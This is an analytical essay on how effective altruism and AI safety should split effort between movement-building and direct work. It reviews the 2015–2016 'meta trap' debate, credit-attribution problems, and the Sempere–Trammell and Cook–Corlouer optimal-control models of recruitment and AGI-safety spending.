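Cotton-Barratt argued that direct work in unproven areas helps a movement recruit by making it credible. In his view, a movement with too little direct work invites criticism and has trouble explaining what it is about. Global poverty charities could already point to proven programmes, but he thought a lack of credible direct work was slowing the growth of attention to existential risk. He argued that researchers in that field should choose projects that show outsiders a believable way to help, even if other projects would do more good in the short term.

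Two struggling fields offer some support. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked at cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and were dismissive of the established sciences closest to them. Scientists in those established fields resented the attention and tried to keep the newcomers out. According to one cryonicist, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser stressed that the two fields may have grown slowly simply because their central claims are doubtful, and was very unsure whether the early publicity made a difference.

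Survey evidence from AI safety and related fields suggests the opposite. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal accepts that direct work can attract people by showing that there is something important to do. But when Bergal's team asked 329 people in 2023 for the four main influences on their careers, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Only nine people (3%) named Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and seven of them mentioned its training camps.

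These answers may understate the role of research. A student who joins a university group may not mention the papers that persuaded its organisers that the subject was serious. Another 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, which could count as either direct work or recruitment. Still, the survey suggests that research rarely brings people into the field without help from programmes designed to recruit them.

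Cotton-Barratt did not say how much direct work a young movement needs to stay credible. Ord had argued, in a comment on Wage's essay which Tomasik quotes, that an organisation would not grow much if it recruited people only to recruit more people. He wrote that it would be far more convincing if it spent a large part of its time, "maybe half", on direct work.

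## The 2015 and 2016 dispute over a fixed share for promotion

In 2015, effective altruists argued about how much of their effort should go to promoting their own movement, which supplied much of the early AI safety workforce. Some settled on about half, as Ord had. In the conference talk *Why Global Poverty?*, Jeff Kaufman (2015) supported substantial effort on growth but doubted that a movement could spend years only growing and then switch to helping people, because by then everyone would have organised their work around growth. Kaufman tried to divide personal effort equally between growing the movement and helping people.

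### The meta trap

Two weeks later, Peter Wildeford (2015), then writing as Peter Hurford, named this worry in *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it*. "Meta" was the movement's word for work one step removed from a cause, such as persuading other people to donate to it. In theory, each further step does more good. If a donation to a malaria charity does a lot of good, a fundraiser who brings in several such donations does more, and someone who trains fundraisers does more still. Wildeford accepted this reasoning up to a point, but he feared that a movement could follow it until it was good mainly at expanding.

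Wildeford had funded a version of one such plan. In the plan, a donor pays an employee to find volunteer mentors. The mentors advise new university groups, which recruit students who later give to charity. The employee might be bad at finding mentors, the groups might never start, or the students might not donate. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of working, the plan would work only about a third of the time. Wildeford acknowledged that a large enough payoff can make up for that, but he worried that an extra step might add more risk than benefit.

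He also described ways the whole movement could go wrong. As a student he had joked about a "Club Club" that existed only to recruit members for itself. Effective altruism could end up like that if recruiters told newcomers that recruiting was the best thing they could do. Donating to promotion also lets people avoid working out which problems matter most. And because nobody knows how much time is left, people may prepare for too long and leave too little time for the work itself.

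Finally, promotion may not be the best way to grow. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, did little marketing, but its research attracted many donors, including a large foundation. Stefan Schubert replied in a comment on Wildeford's essay that a movement needs only a few such examples to point to, and that more would add little to recruitment.

Wildeford proposed that people be more sceptical of plans with more steps, and that more people take a substantial stake in direct work. He aimed to split his donations evenly between meta projects and GiveWell's recommended charities, though he was unsure that 50% was right. He did not think the movement had fallen into the trap yet.

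### Todd's reply and the problem of definitions

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours thought readers had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. In *Why we need more meta*, Todd (2015) pointed out that donors had given about $40 million on GiveWell's recommendations in 2014, while meta work had received only a couple of million. Meta work's share was therefore below 5%, and a 50:50 split would require a tenfold increase. Todd guessed that the best share was 10–20%, which was lower than Wildeford's figure but still meant at least doubling the existing effort.

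Todd said meta work looked more popular than it was because the people who like it most are the ones who write on forums and attend conferences. Wildeford answered that he had been writing for those people and had not meant to advise the world as a whole. The two were discussing different groups, so both could have been right.

Todd and Wildeford also meant different things by "meta". Todd included marketing for specific causes and research on which causes deserve priority. Wildeford was mainly worried about promoting effective altruism in general, and thought research on priorities should count as direct work. A reader of Todd's post tried to settle the matter by adding up organisations' budgets, and found $4.2 million for meta work and $52 million for direct charities. GiveWell accounted for half of the $4.2 million, so counting its research as direct work halves the share for meta work.

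The table also includes a much later estimate. In *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) considered longtermists, who give priority to the long-term future, and asked which of their activities would still benefit the world if their whole community disappeared. Recruitment and fundraising fail this test, and so does almost all AI alignment research, because its main use is to guide later researchers. He estimated that less than 10% of the total work passes.

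| What counts as promotion or preparation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Todd's estimate for 2014 | Under 5% |
| The reader's budget count, with GiveWell as meta | 7.5% |
| The same count, with GiveWell as direct work | 3.7% |
| The reader's revised count, with some organisations left out as unclear | 5% |
| Number of donations in a 2014 survey of effective altruists | 20% |
| Cotton-Barratt's test, applied to longtermists in 2022 | Over 90% |

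These rows cover different years and groups, but differing definitions explain much of the gap. A 50:50 rule would require far more recruiting by Todd's count and far less preparation by Cotton-Barratt's. Under his test, Cotton-Barratt counted an AI alignment textbook as direct work, but Aaron Scher objected in a comment that a textbook achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Scher also could not tell whether the test covered a machine-learning course whose graduates would carry on without the community.

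The definitions matter just as much now that budgets are larger. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) counted $419 million in meta funding in effective altruism from 2021 to 2023. Leaving out the $92 million for research on priorities would lower that total by 22%. The movement's total funding is also uncertain. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) suspected that most of the money going to the movement's causes came from funders that such counts leave out.

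### Weak feedback and double-counted credit

Todd's strongest evidence was that many meta charities appeared to have moved more than ten dollars for each dollar they spent. In *Thoughts on the "Meta Trap"*, Rohin Shah (2016) explained why such figures could be too high. Shah, who was coordinating local effective altruism groups at the time, thought most meta charities deserved more money but worried that impressive ratios would later lead donors to give them too much.

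Credit is hard to divide when several organisations try to influence the same people. In Shah's example, Alice joins a local group, attends a workshop, reads career advice and takes two pledges to donate. The five organisations behind these each spend $1,000 on her, and together they cause her to do an extra $2,000 worth of good. If she would have done none of that good had any one of them been missing, each can correctly report a return of two to one, even though together they spent $5,000 to gain $2,000. The same problem arises with an AI safety researcher who passed through a university group, a course and a fellowship.

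Todd replied with an example in which asking people what they would otherwise have done gives too little credit. A workshop and then a talk each make people 10 percentage points more likely to take a pledge. Carla goes from 90% to 100% at the workshop, but later says that the talk would have persuaded her anyway, so the workshop's organisers get no credit for her. They also get none for Bob, whom they moved from 80% to 90% before the talk persuaded him. Shah thought this result depended on the small effects Todd had chosen. If a local group raises a student's chance of pledging to 30% and a workshop then produces a pledge on the spot, both may claim most of the credit. The method can therefore give too little or too much credit, and neither Shah nor Todd had data on which error was more common.

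The time that a project takes from other people is easier to check. One project to start local groups reported between $187 and $1,270 of benefit per hour of staff time, without counting the roughly 20 hours that founders spent on each group. When Shah included those hours, the range was $167 to $890, and it fell to about $200 under a more pessimistic assumption about how many groups survived. Todd thought the founders might have given up little of value, because the time would have come out of other student activities. Shah strongly disagreed, and a commenter who had led a student group for about ten hours a week said they would probably have spent that time on another class, a paid teaching job or research. In 2021 Shah added that people training AI safety researchers often asked others for an hour or two of help, and doubted that they counted this time.

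Poor feedback makes these errors hard to notice. A team that supports local groups may measure its success by the number of large groups, and the groups may measure theirs by the number of pledges. Students who sign up because of free food and social pressure improve both numbers, even if they soon drop out. If each of five organisations in a chain overestimated its effect by 50%, the combined estimate would be more than seven times the true effect. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested that recruiters may not notice when they run out of easy successes, because the later results are slow and ambiguous.

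This argument favours direct work only if direct work has better feedback. In 2015 Kaufman thought it was hard to tell what had led someone to join the movement, but even harder to tell whether theoretical research on AI risk was making anyone safer. Safety researchers can now get quicker feedback by running experiments on AI systems, but they still can't easily tell whether a successful experiment has reduced the risk of catastrophe.

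In 2021, Shah thought the essay's biggest weakness was its lack of proof that any of these traps had occurred. Todd had asked for such evidence in 2016. Shah had argued in 2016 that the next dollar given to a meta organisation probably achieved much less than the average dollar, but by 2021 thought that returns were more likely to be rising than falling.

### Whether any fixed percentage can be right

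In the invented example from the opening section, Todd's upper figure of 20% is the best share if entrants have 2.8 useful years, and Wildeford's 50% is best if they have 4.5. If recruiters brought in twice as many people, half as many useful years would justify the same shares. Neither Wildeford nor Todd gave a horizon or estimated how returns would change, so their percentages were guesses.

A fixed share may still be a useful hedge when nobody knows the horizon. The next table compares a 15% share, the middle of Todd's range, with an equal split in the same example.

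| Useful years per entrant | Direct work with the best share, in person-years | With 15% in field-building | With 50% in field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,025 | 972 | 724 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,095 | 947 |
| 5 | 1,625 | 1,462 | 1,618 |

With 15% in field-building, the field falls at most about 10% short of the best result in these three cases. With 50%, it loses 29% if entrants have one useful year. If recruiting fails completely, a 15% share gives up only 15% of the year's direct work. But if entrants have ten useful years, that share leaves the field about a third short of the best result. A share in Todd's range is a sensible hedge if the field expects to have a few years left, but not if it may have decades.

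Leaders of the movement later gave answers close to Todd's. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at a 2024 forum for those who run community-building organisations. On average, they would have given 10.2% of the movement's money to building effective altruism and related communities, and about another 5.5% to research on priorities, which Todd had counted as meta.

On average, the same people valued one more person of a typical junior employee's calibre at about $2 million. If it were possible to reliably find such people for much less, a 10% share would be too low. The answers are compatible if suitable people are so scarce that extra spending would bring in few of them, but the respondents may also have been inconsistent. They had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found the hiring questions too difficult.

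Todd did not want individual donors to match the ideal overall split in their own giving. He argued that someone who thinks meta work should get 10–20% but sees it getting 5% should give most of their money to it, perhaps keeping a quarter for direct work to learn and set an example. A commenter on Todd's post went further and told donors to look for the best use of the next dollar, whatever the overall balance. Another replied that donors need some sense of the balance, because promotion and direct work are so hard to compare project by project.

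Some reasons to keep doing both also don't depend on an exact percentage. Cotton-Barratt noted that organisations and careers can't change direction instantly, that direct work shows people what they should be preparing for, and that some of the best opportunities may come early. Preparation can also reveal better direct work. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman (2022) still found the arguments against too much preparation convincing but regretted how the 2015 talk had applied them. The talk had recommended global poverty for the direct half and had overlooked the value of finding out what people could usefully do about existential risk.

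### Separate careers or mixed roles

A movement can divide its effort well and still recruit badly if its recruiters know too little about the work. In 2022, effective altruists debated whether community building should be a separate career. Specialisation usually makes people better at their jobs, and running events, marketing and teaching beginners all take practice. But recruiters who rarely talk to researchers may look for people the field no longer needs, or be unable to answer promising candidates' questions. In bad cases, their lack of knowledge could do harm. A separate group of recruiters might also gain too much control over who gets in.

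Supporters of mixed roles wanted researchers to give talks and mentor newcomers, and they wanted more people to move between direct work and community building during their careers. They suggested that community builders spend at least 20% of their time learning in detail what direct work needs. This could mean ten weeks a year or one year in five, and might include doing some direct work. They acknowledged that the figure was a guess and that 12% or 30% was also plausible. It did not apply to caterers, software engineers and other professionals who don't decide what kind of community to build.

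Experienced community builders thought 20% was too high for many roles. A grantmaker in the area found that new directions in AI safety research almost never changed a funding decision, because research teams kept asking for very bright, hard-working people with a gift for mathematics or computer science. To this grantmaker, 5–10% seemed closer to right, with much of the knowledge coming from conversations with specialists. A manager at a career-advice organisation warned that staff in larger teams have only 30–60% of their time free for their main project, so spending 20% on something else would take between a third and two thirds of that time.

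A community builder who gives up 20% of working hours has to make the remaining hours 25% more productive to break even, if the time given up produces no useful direct work. That gain seems plausible for someone who chooses which researchers to train or fund, but much less so for someone who runs a beginners' course that others designed. During the debate, supporters of the 20% rule accepted that the share should depend on how important a person's decisions are.

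## Sempere and Trammell's growth model, 2021

A small, poor movement may need to devote a different share to promotion than a large, rich one, and the share a movement chooses today affects its size and wealth later. Todd and Wildeford each proposed a single share, whatever the movement's size or wealth. In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021), Nuño Sempere and the economist Philip Trammell instead treated the choice as a problem of optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a schedule of decisions to maximise a final goal. They had effective altruism in mind and hoped to improve on decisions its members were making by intuition.

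### Money, people and five parameters

The model describes a movement with a stock of money, K, and a number of members, N. At each moment, the movement spends some money on direct work and some on recruitment, and invests the rest. Members can do direct work or recruit. In one version of the model, they can also "earn to give", which means taking an ordinary job and donating the pay, and the movement can hire outsiders. Another version allows neither.

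Two equations of motion describe how the stocks change from year to year. They appear in an early draft of the paper, Sempere's *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2021). With some symbols renamed, they are

K′ = rK − k<sub>D</sub> − k<sub>R</sub> + we<sup>γt</sup>N<sub>E</sub>

N′ = −dN + βe<sup>ht</sup>(k<sub>R</sub><sup>λ</sup> × N<sub>R</sub><sup>1−λ</sup>)<sup>ε</sup>

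K′ and N′ are the yearly changes in money and members. Money earns a return r, and the movement spends k<sub>D</sub> on direct work and k<sub>R</sub> on recruitment. The last term of the money equation is the pay of the N<sub>E</sub> members who earn to give. If N<sub>E</sub> is negative, the movement hires outsiders at the same wage.

In the equation for members, a fraction d leave or die each year, and recruitment brings in new ones. Recruitment needs money and N<sub>R</sub> recruiters. β measures how easy recruitment is, h how quickly it gets easier, λ how much money matters compared with recruiters' time, and ε how quickly returns diminish. With the draft's sample values of λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.44, doubling both the money and the recruiters brings in only 36% more new members.

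The movement tries to maximise the total value of its direct work over all future time. Five parameters matter most for the results:

| Symbol | Meaning | Sample value in Sempere's draft |
|---|---|---|
| r | Yearly return on invested money, after inflation | 6% |
| δ | Discount rate: the yearly risk of losing everything, including through a global catastrophe, plus any preference for earlier benefits | 0.5% |
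| d | Fraction of members who leave or die each year | 5% |
| γ | Yearly growth in what one person's labour can produce | 3% |
| η | Curvature of value: how quickly extra direct work loses value as the total grows | 1.1 |

If η is 0, the thousandth malaria net does as much good as the first. If η is 1, doubling the amount of direct work halves the value of one more unit, and with a higher η that value falls faster.

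Sempere and Trammell call a movement patient if its discount rate, δ, is less than r − γη. Invested money grows by r a year, while rising productivity makes direct work more plentiful, so each further unit of work loses value at a rate of γη. Saving is therefore worthwhile for a patient movement. With the sample values, r − γη is 2.7% and δ is 0.5%, so the movement is patient. Its money then grows faster than its members' productivity, and people become the scarce resource.

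### Why the split of people settles down

A patient movement eventually approaches a constant size, with a constant fraction of its members doing direct work and a constant fraction recruiting. Departures rise in proportion to membership, while recruitment has diminishing returns, so at some size the recruits only just replace the people who leave.

An invented example, similar to the one in the opening section, shows how many recruiters a movement should have. It leaves out money and productivity growth. R recruiters bring in 20√R people a year, all as productive as existing members, and 5% of members leave each year. One more recruiter adds 10/√R people a year, who stay for 20 years on average, or about 18 after discounting at 0.5%. The movement should keep adding recruiters until one more would add no more direct work than that person would have done instead of recruiting, which happens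 at about 33,000 recruiters. They bring in about 3,600 people a year, just enough to maintain a membership of 73,000.

| Members who leave each year | Discount rate | Long-run size | Share of members who recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 72,700 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 19,000 | 48% |
| 5% | 10% | 26,700 | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 25% |

In this example, the best share of effort to put into recruiting is half of d ÷ (d + δ), where d is the departure rate and δ is the discount rate. When the discount rate is low, doubling the departure rate shrinks the movement by almost three quarters but barely changes the best share. A high discount rate lowers the share a lot, because most of a recruit's work comes years after the recruiting.

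The constant size also depends on money being a poor replacement for recruiters. In a comment on the post, Sempere gave an example in which recruiters' time limits recruitment no matter how much money is available, so growth has to stop. If recruitment depends on the square root of recruiters multiplied by money, a movement with growing wealth can always spend enough to recruit more people than leave. Sempere considered the limit reasonable but accepted that only evidence about real movements could settle the matter. In AI safety, MATS Research found a shortage of mentors, which suggests that money can't easily replace experienced people, at least in training.

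The draft used a recruitment equation without this limit, and its results differ. With its sample values, membership grows by about 3% a year forever. Sempere compared this with a rule of thumb under which half the members recruit, half do direct work and the movement spends 1% of its money a year. Long-run membership growth is then 2.7% a year. Any other constant split of people would give the same long-run rate, though the movement's size at a given date would differ. A movement therefore can't judge its split from its long-run growth rate alone.

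### Why the money goes to one activity

In the long run, the model allocates money differently from people. Spending on direct work and spending on recruitment both grow exponentially, but almost always at different rates, so nearly all the money eventually goes to whichever grows faster. Spending grows faster on the activity where money can more easily replace people. For example, if software can do much of the research but only people can recruit, money should eventually go to research.

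Suppose spending on direct work grows by 5% a year and spending on recruitment by 3%, starting from equal amounts. Direct work gets 55% of the money after ten years, 87% after a century and 98% after two centuries. Spending on recruitment still rises every year, and the budget takes a very long time to become one-sided.

Sempere and Trammell call the case in which nearly all spending goes to recruitment "Ponzi-esque". A constant fraction of members would still do direct work, unlike in Wildeford's club that exists only to recruit for itself. The movement would be spending its money to find more of the people it lacks. Even a movement making the best possible choices can therefore spend most of its money on recruitment while most of its people do direct work, or the reverse. Todd's estimate of under 5% for meta work was a share of money, so it is weak evidence about how members should spend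 their time.

The model also changed Trammell's mind about earning to give. On a podcast in March 2020, he had argued that the balance between the movement's money and its people would simply fluctuate, so members should keep earning to prepare for a time when money was scarce again. In the model, a patient movement accumulates money faster than people, and in the long run it does better to hire outsiders than to send its own members out to earn. Sempere and Trammell presented this argument as tentative. It might not apply to members who can earn far more than they could contribute in other ways, or to a movement that is still poor.

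The draft gives a rule for young movements that is easier to use than its long-run results. If money spent on recruitment yields 10% a year and investments yield 6%, the movement should spend more on recruitment until the return on recruitment falls to just above 6%. The amount needed doesn't depend on how rich the movement is. A poor movement might need to borrow, and if it can't, it should put nearly all its money into recruitment at first. Sempere called this explanation a hypothesis because the return on recruitment depends on what the recruits will later do, which makes it hard to calculate.

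### Guessed departures and unprompted recruits

In the comments on Sempere and Trammell's post, Charles He questioned whether evidence supported the departure rate. Sempere replied with a link to data on people leaving effective altruism. Still, the 5% in the draft is only a sample value, and raising it to 10% in the example above reduces the movement's final size from 73,000 to 19,000.

He also pointed out that many people find a movement through online writing or by seeing its direct work, without being recruited. Other movements have grown geometrically for some time without expensive recruitment. Unprompted arrivals offset departures, so d should be the net loss without recruitment. If arrivals outnumber departures, d is negative and the argument for a constant size fails. According to a note in the draft, Trammell strongly suspected that departures and deaths greatly outweigh spontaneous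 growth. That may have been true of effective altruism, but it is doubtful for AI safety in the years after ChatGPT's release, when public interest brought in people whom no programme had sought out.

Michael Dickens objected that movements lose money as well as members, because donors lose interest and charities drift away from their original aims. Dickens suspected that including this would change the main conclusions, but had not solved the revised model. Trammell answered that it amounts to a lower r, which doesn't change the results for patient movements but makes a real movement more likely to be impatient. The effect could be large. If money left at 5% a year, as members do in the draft, r would fall from 6% to 1%, and with the other sample values no movement with a positive discount rate would count as patient.

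In 2021, effective altruism had more money than it could readily use, which seemed to fit the model. He thought a long rise in share prices and the cryptocurrency boom explained this better. In the same discussion, Todd warned that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the movement's main donors, could easily lose 90% of its value. FTX went bankrupt a year later, which showed that money can leave quickly.

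Sempere and Trammell hoped their work would encourage people to measure the parameters that matter most, especially the returns to recruitment. Not all later tools address the overall split between direct work and movement building. Rethink Priorities explicitly left it out of a tool it published in 2025 for distributing resources among movement-building projects.

### Recruits who look at the track record

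In the model, direct work does not affect recruitment, although Cotton-Barratt had argued in 2015 that direct work attracts people. Daniel Eth suggested adding this effect. Trammell agreed that it might be important and sketched how it could work. People would start with an estimate of how effective the movement is, revise it based on the movement's track record, and then decide whether to contribute their time or money.

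Sempere doubted that more direct work would always attract more people, because newcomers would not be much more impressed by $2 billion of good a year than by $1 billion. Eth replied that a visible success, such as curing malaria, would impress them more than a failed attempt, and that AI safety would attract more people if the field seemed to be making real progress. If Eth is right, direct work deserves a larger share of effort than the model gives it, but the gain would come mostly from a few recognisable achievements.

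Todd suggested a way to handle activities that both build the movement and do direct work. A movement can decide what fraction of its effort should go to movement building, then look for the activities that bring in the most people, even if some of them look a lot like direct work. Todd expected either the recruiting effect or the direct benefit to dominate in most projects, so it would usually be safe to count only the larger one. This fails when the two are of similar size. For example, it would undervalue a research fellowship that produces useful papers and also trains new researchers.

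### What the model cannot tell a field with a few years left

For a movement that cannot hire outsiders or earn to give, all of the model's main results describe where it ends up after a very long time. In the invented example, a movement of 1,000 people that kept 45% of its members recruiting would have about 3,600 members after five years and 7,100 after ten, and would need 44 years to reach half its final size. If work stopped mattering after two years, the movement would have done about 19% less direct work than if nobody had recruited. The example also favors recruitment, because new members start useful work immediately, as they do in Sempere's equations.

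A short horizon also makes a movement impatient. Suppose transformative AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving and ending the period in which the movement's work matters. This chance then counts towards δ. With the draft's other values, the movement stays patient only if the chance is below about 2.2% a year, a rate that gives even odds of arrival within about 30 years. Ord's median date of 2038 corresponds to a chance of nearly 6% a year. A field that accepts a forecast like Ord's therefore can't rely on the results for patient movements, unless it expects its money and people to remain useful after transformative AI arrives.

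The model also leaves out the main purpose of AI safety work, which is to lower the risk of a global catastrophe. The discount rate includes the yearly risk of one, but nothing the movement does can change that risk. Direct work in the model is like handing out malaria nets, which helps people without affecting how much time the movement has. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year, the expected time left is ten years, and research that permanently lowered the risk to 9% would extend it by more than a year. The model doesn't count the value of what happens in that extra time, so it is likely to undervalue early safety research.

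Sempere and Trammell acknowledged this omission, along with the lack of any research that makes later work more efficient, and wanted future models to include both. They built their model for a movement with a long future. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 spending model later added a deadline based on AI timelines.

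## Cook and Corlouer's spending model, 2022

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that things go well when AGI arrives, at an unknown date. Like Sempere and Trammell, they used optimal control, but their equations have no exact solution, so they used a computer to search for a good spending schedule, which may not be the best one.

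Cook and Corlouer built a main model of money and, in an appendix, an alternate model of the movement's whole capacity, including its people. The alternate model more closely matches the choice between field-building and direct work. They focused on the main model because a funder can count dollars more easily than it can sort activities into those that build capacity and those that use it up.

### Capacity that grows and work that goes stale

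The alternate model has two stocks. K contains things that grow, such as people, skills, trust, money and some kinds of knowledge. C contains direct work that helps right away but soon loses its value, such as building safety ideas into current AI systems or asking favours of AI developers and policymakers. The movement can draw down K to produce C, which Cook and Corlouer call crunching. With x as the amount of capacity crunched per year, the stocks change as follows:

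K′ = r(t)K − x

C′ = c(t)x<sup>η</sup> − λC

Capacity grows at a rate r and shrinks by the amount the movement uses up on direct work ("crunching"). Crunching adds to the stock of direct work, with diminishing returns, while the existing stock decays.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r(t) | Yearly growth of capacity without crunching | 40% at first, falling to 20% |
| η | Returns exponent: how slowly returns to crunching diminish | 0.3 |
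| c(t) | Direct work per unit of crunching, compared with 2015 | 0.6 in 2022, falling to 0.5 as competition for influence grows |
| λ | Rate at which direct work loses its value | 0.5 |
| d | Discount rate, mainly for catastrophes unrelated to AGI | 2% |

An exponent of 0.3 means returns diminish steeply. Doubling the rate of crunching produces only 23% more direct work, and crunching ten times as fast produces about twice as much. A movement therefore gets more work out of its capacity by spreading its crunching over many years than by concentrating it in one.

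Decay is a reason to wait, because work done long before AGI arrives will be nearly useless by then. Cook and Corlouer say 37% of direct work is still useful after one year. But their decay rate of 0.5 leaves 61% after one year and 37% after two, so either the rate or the description is wrong.

If AGI arrives at time t, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of the direct work available:

Q(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−κ(C − σ)</sup>)

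Here σ is the amount of direct work that gives an even chance of success, and κ sets how steep the curve is. Extra work helps most around σ. It hardly helps far below σ, or far above it, where success is already nearly certain. To position the curve, Cook and Corlouer asked how likely success would be if the movement crunched half its capacity for a year and AGI then arrived. They used 50% for an easy problem, 25% for a medium one and 10% for a hard one.

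The movement then chooses its crunching schedule to maximise

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e<sup>−dt</sup> dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t. For each possible date, this multiplies the chance of AGI arriving then by the chance of success, applies the discount and adds up the results. Forethought likewise recommends considering both how likely each timeline is and how much people could achieve in it.

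### How much to crunch each year

If the median date for AGI is 2030, the best schedule spends between 5% and 10% of capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it spends no more than about 3% a year at first. Even with a median only eight years away, the movement should leave most of its capacity to grow.

These percentages are not the share of people who should do direct work, because the equations treat crunched capacity as used up, like spent money. A researcher who spends a year on direct work is still available afterwards, so the movement loses only the growth they could have produced instead.

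The crunching rate can be roughly converted into the share of the movement doing direct work, though Cook and Corlouer did not do this. Suppose all growth comes from people who work on it, and a share s of the movement does direct work. Capacity then grows at (1 − s)r instead of r. This has the same effect on capacity as crunching a fraction sr of it each year, so s is the crunching rate divided by r.

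| Median date for AGI | Crunching per year | Share doing direct work if r is 40% | Share doing direct work if r is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 5–10% | 13–25% | 25–50% |
| 2040 or 2050 | Up to 3% | Up to 8% | Up to 15% |

On this reading, at least half the movement should build capacity in every case, far more than the 10–20% that Todd suggested for meta work. Much of the gap arises because capacity is defined to include knowledge as well as people, so a researcher who works out a lasting theory is building capacity, much as under Cotton-Barratt's 2022 test. Some capacity also grows without anyone's labour, as invested money does. If people cause only part of the growth, moving them to direct work slows it less, and the best share for direct work is higher than in the table.

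### Why the heaviest crunching comes late

In all of Cook and Corlouer's results for this model, crunching peaks after the most likely date for AGI. One reader found this very counterintuitive and asked whether it was absurd enough to discredit the model.

It is better to crunch more later as long as capacity grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls, with a small adjustment for the discount rate. For example, suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 5% this year and 4.5% next year. Work done next year is 10% less likely to be needed, but if capacity grows by 20%, the movement can do more of it.

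The most likely date for AGI is also much earlier than the median, because Cook and Corlouer used log-normal curves, which rise quickly, peak early and have a long tail. For a median of 2030, they assumed a 75% chance of AGI by 2040. A log-normal curve that starts in 2022 and fits both figures peaks in about 2024. The curves with medians of 2040 and 2050 peak in about 2027 and 2033. This part of the result is therefore less strange than it sounds, since someone who expects AGI around 2030 could reasonably save the greatest effort for some time after 2024.

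The growth assumption is harder to defend. The yearly chance of AGI never falls by as much as 20% a year on the 2030 curve, and it falls more slowly on the others, so capacity that grows by at least 20% a year always grows faster than the chance of AGI falls. The movement still doesn't wait forever, because the first bit of crunching each year is very productive and extra work later adds little once success is nearly certain.

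If nobody crunched, growth of 20% a year would multiply the movement's capacity by about 165 between 2022 and 2050. That rate is plausible for a few years, since parts of the field have already grown faster. But Ord and Cotton-Barratt both expected growth to level off, as it does in Sempere and Trammell's model. If growth slowed enough, the heaviest crunching would come earlier. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that rapid growth will be permanent, but not to doubt the method.

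Cook and Corlouer acknowledged another weakness in their model's AGI timelines. A log-normal curve starts at zero, so it gives AGI little chance of arriving in the next few years. With a median of 2040, for example, the chance of arrival in the first two years is about 2%. They expected a curve with more weight on those years to raise the initial rate of crunching.

### Spending money on research and influence

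In the main model, the funder divides its money between research and influence and invests the rest. It maximises the same U, but the chance of success now depends on a quantity called preparedness:

S = (0.6R<sup>0.3</sup> + 0.4I<sup>0.3</sup>)<sup>1/0.3</sup>

R is the stock of research and I is the stock of influence. The formula makes them partial substitutes, so a lot of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. Returns to spending diminish even faster for influence than for research. Influence also fades faster, losing half its value in less than three years.

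The next table shows the best average spending for 2022–2030, as a percentage of the funder's money each year. The figures in brackets show how much higher U is than if the funder spent 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. The problem is called easy, medium or hard if the chance of success would have been 25%, 10% or 4% had AGI arrived in 2022.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
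|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 6–8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5–9% (2%) |

The last column shows a range where Cook and Corlouer gave different figures for the same case in different places. They summarised the results as 5% to 35% a year and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%.

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending when AGI is near and the slowest when it is far off, because the funder starts on the flat part of the S-curve, where a little more preparedness hardly helps. With decades left, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part. If AGI is probably eight years away, waiting is rarely worthwhile. In general, Cook and Corlouer found few cases in which someone who expects AGI soon should save in case it comes late.

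Some readers doubted that funders could spend so much faster and still do good. One suspected that faster spending would do harm, for instance by giving effective altruists a reputation for extravagance. In the model, each extra dollar does less good than the last but never does harm, and good projects never run out. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that real funders had trouble finding and vetting projects that could absorb a lot of money.

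In every case, research and influence each get about half of the spending. Influence here means how much control people concerned about AI risk have over how companies develop AGI, through personal connections or by passing laws. Most work to gain that control is direct work, so the split doesn't show how funders should divide money between direct work and field-building.

Field-building appears in several parts of the model. The stock of research includes skilled safety researchers, so training them counts as research spending. But Cook and Corlouer treated community building as influence when they estimated the price of influence. Persuading people to earn money and donate it counts as an investment. A funder could therefore follow the even split and spend almost any share on field-building.

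Cook and Corlouer warned that different assumptions about diminishing returns could easily change the even split. If research and influence were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money would go to research.

### One rate for many possible futures

Each figure in the table assumes that every input is exactly right. A month later, in *Tristan Cook's Quick takes* (2021), a running series of short posts, Cook tried a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the inputs many times and looks for a policy that does well on average. Cook varied nearly all of the inputs and divided spending equally between research and influence.

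The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best was about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Both results are near the bottom of the original range but above what funders were spending. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

The simulation is probably a better guide for a funder with no firm view about AGI, since rates like 30% depend on a particular date and difficulty. It doesn't help with the split between direct work and field-building, because Cook fixed the only split in the model at 50:50 and did not run the simulation for the alternate model.

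### What a better forecast is worth

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), published that December, examines how much a movement loses by planning for the wrong date. It compares two forecasts. The short one has a median of 2027, and the medium one, from the forecasting site Metaculus, has a median of 2039.

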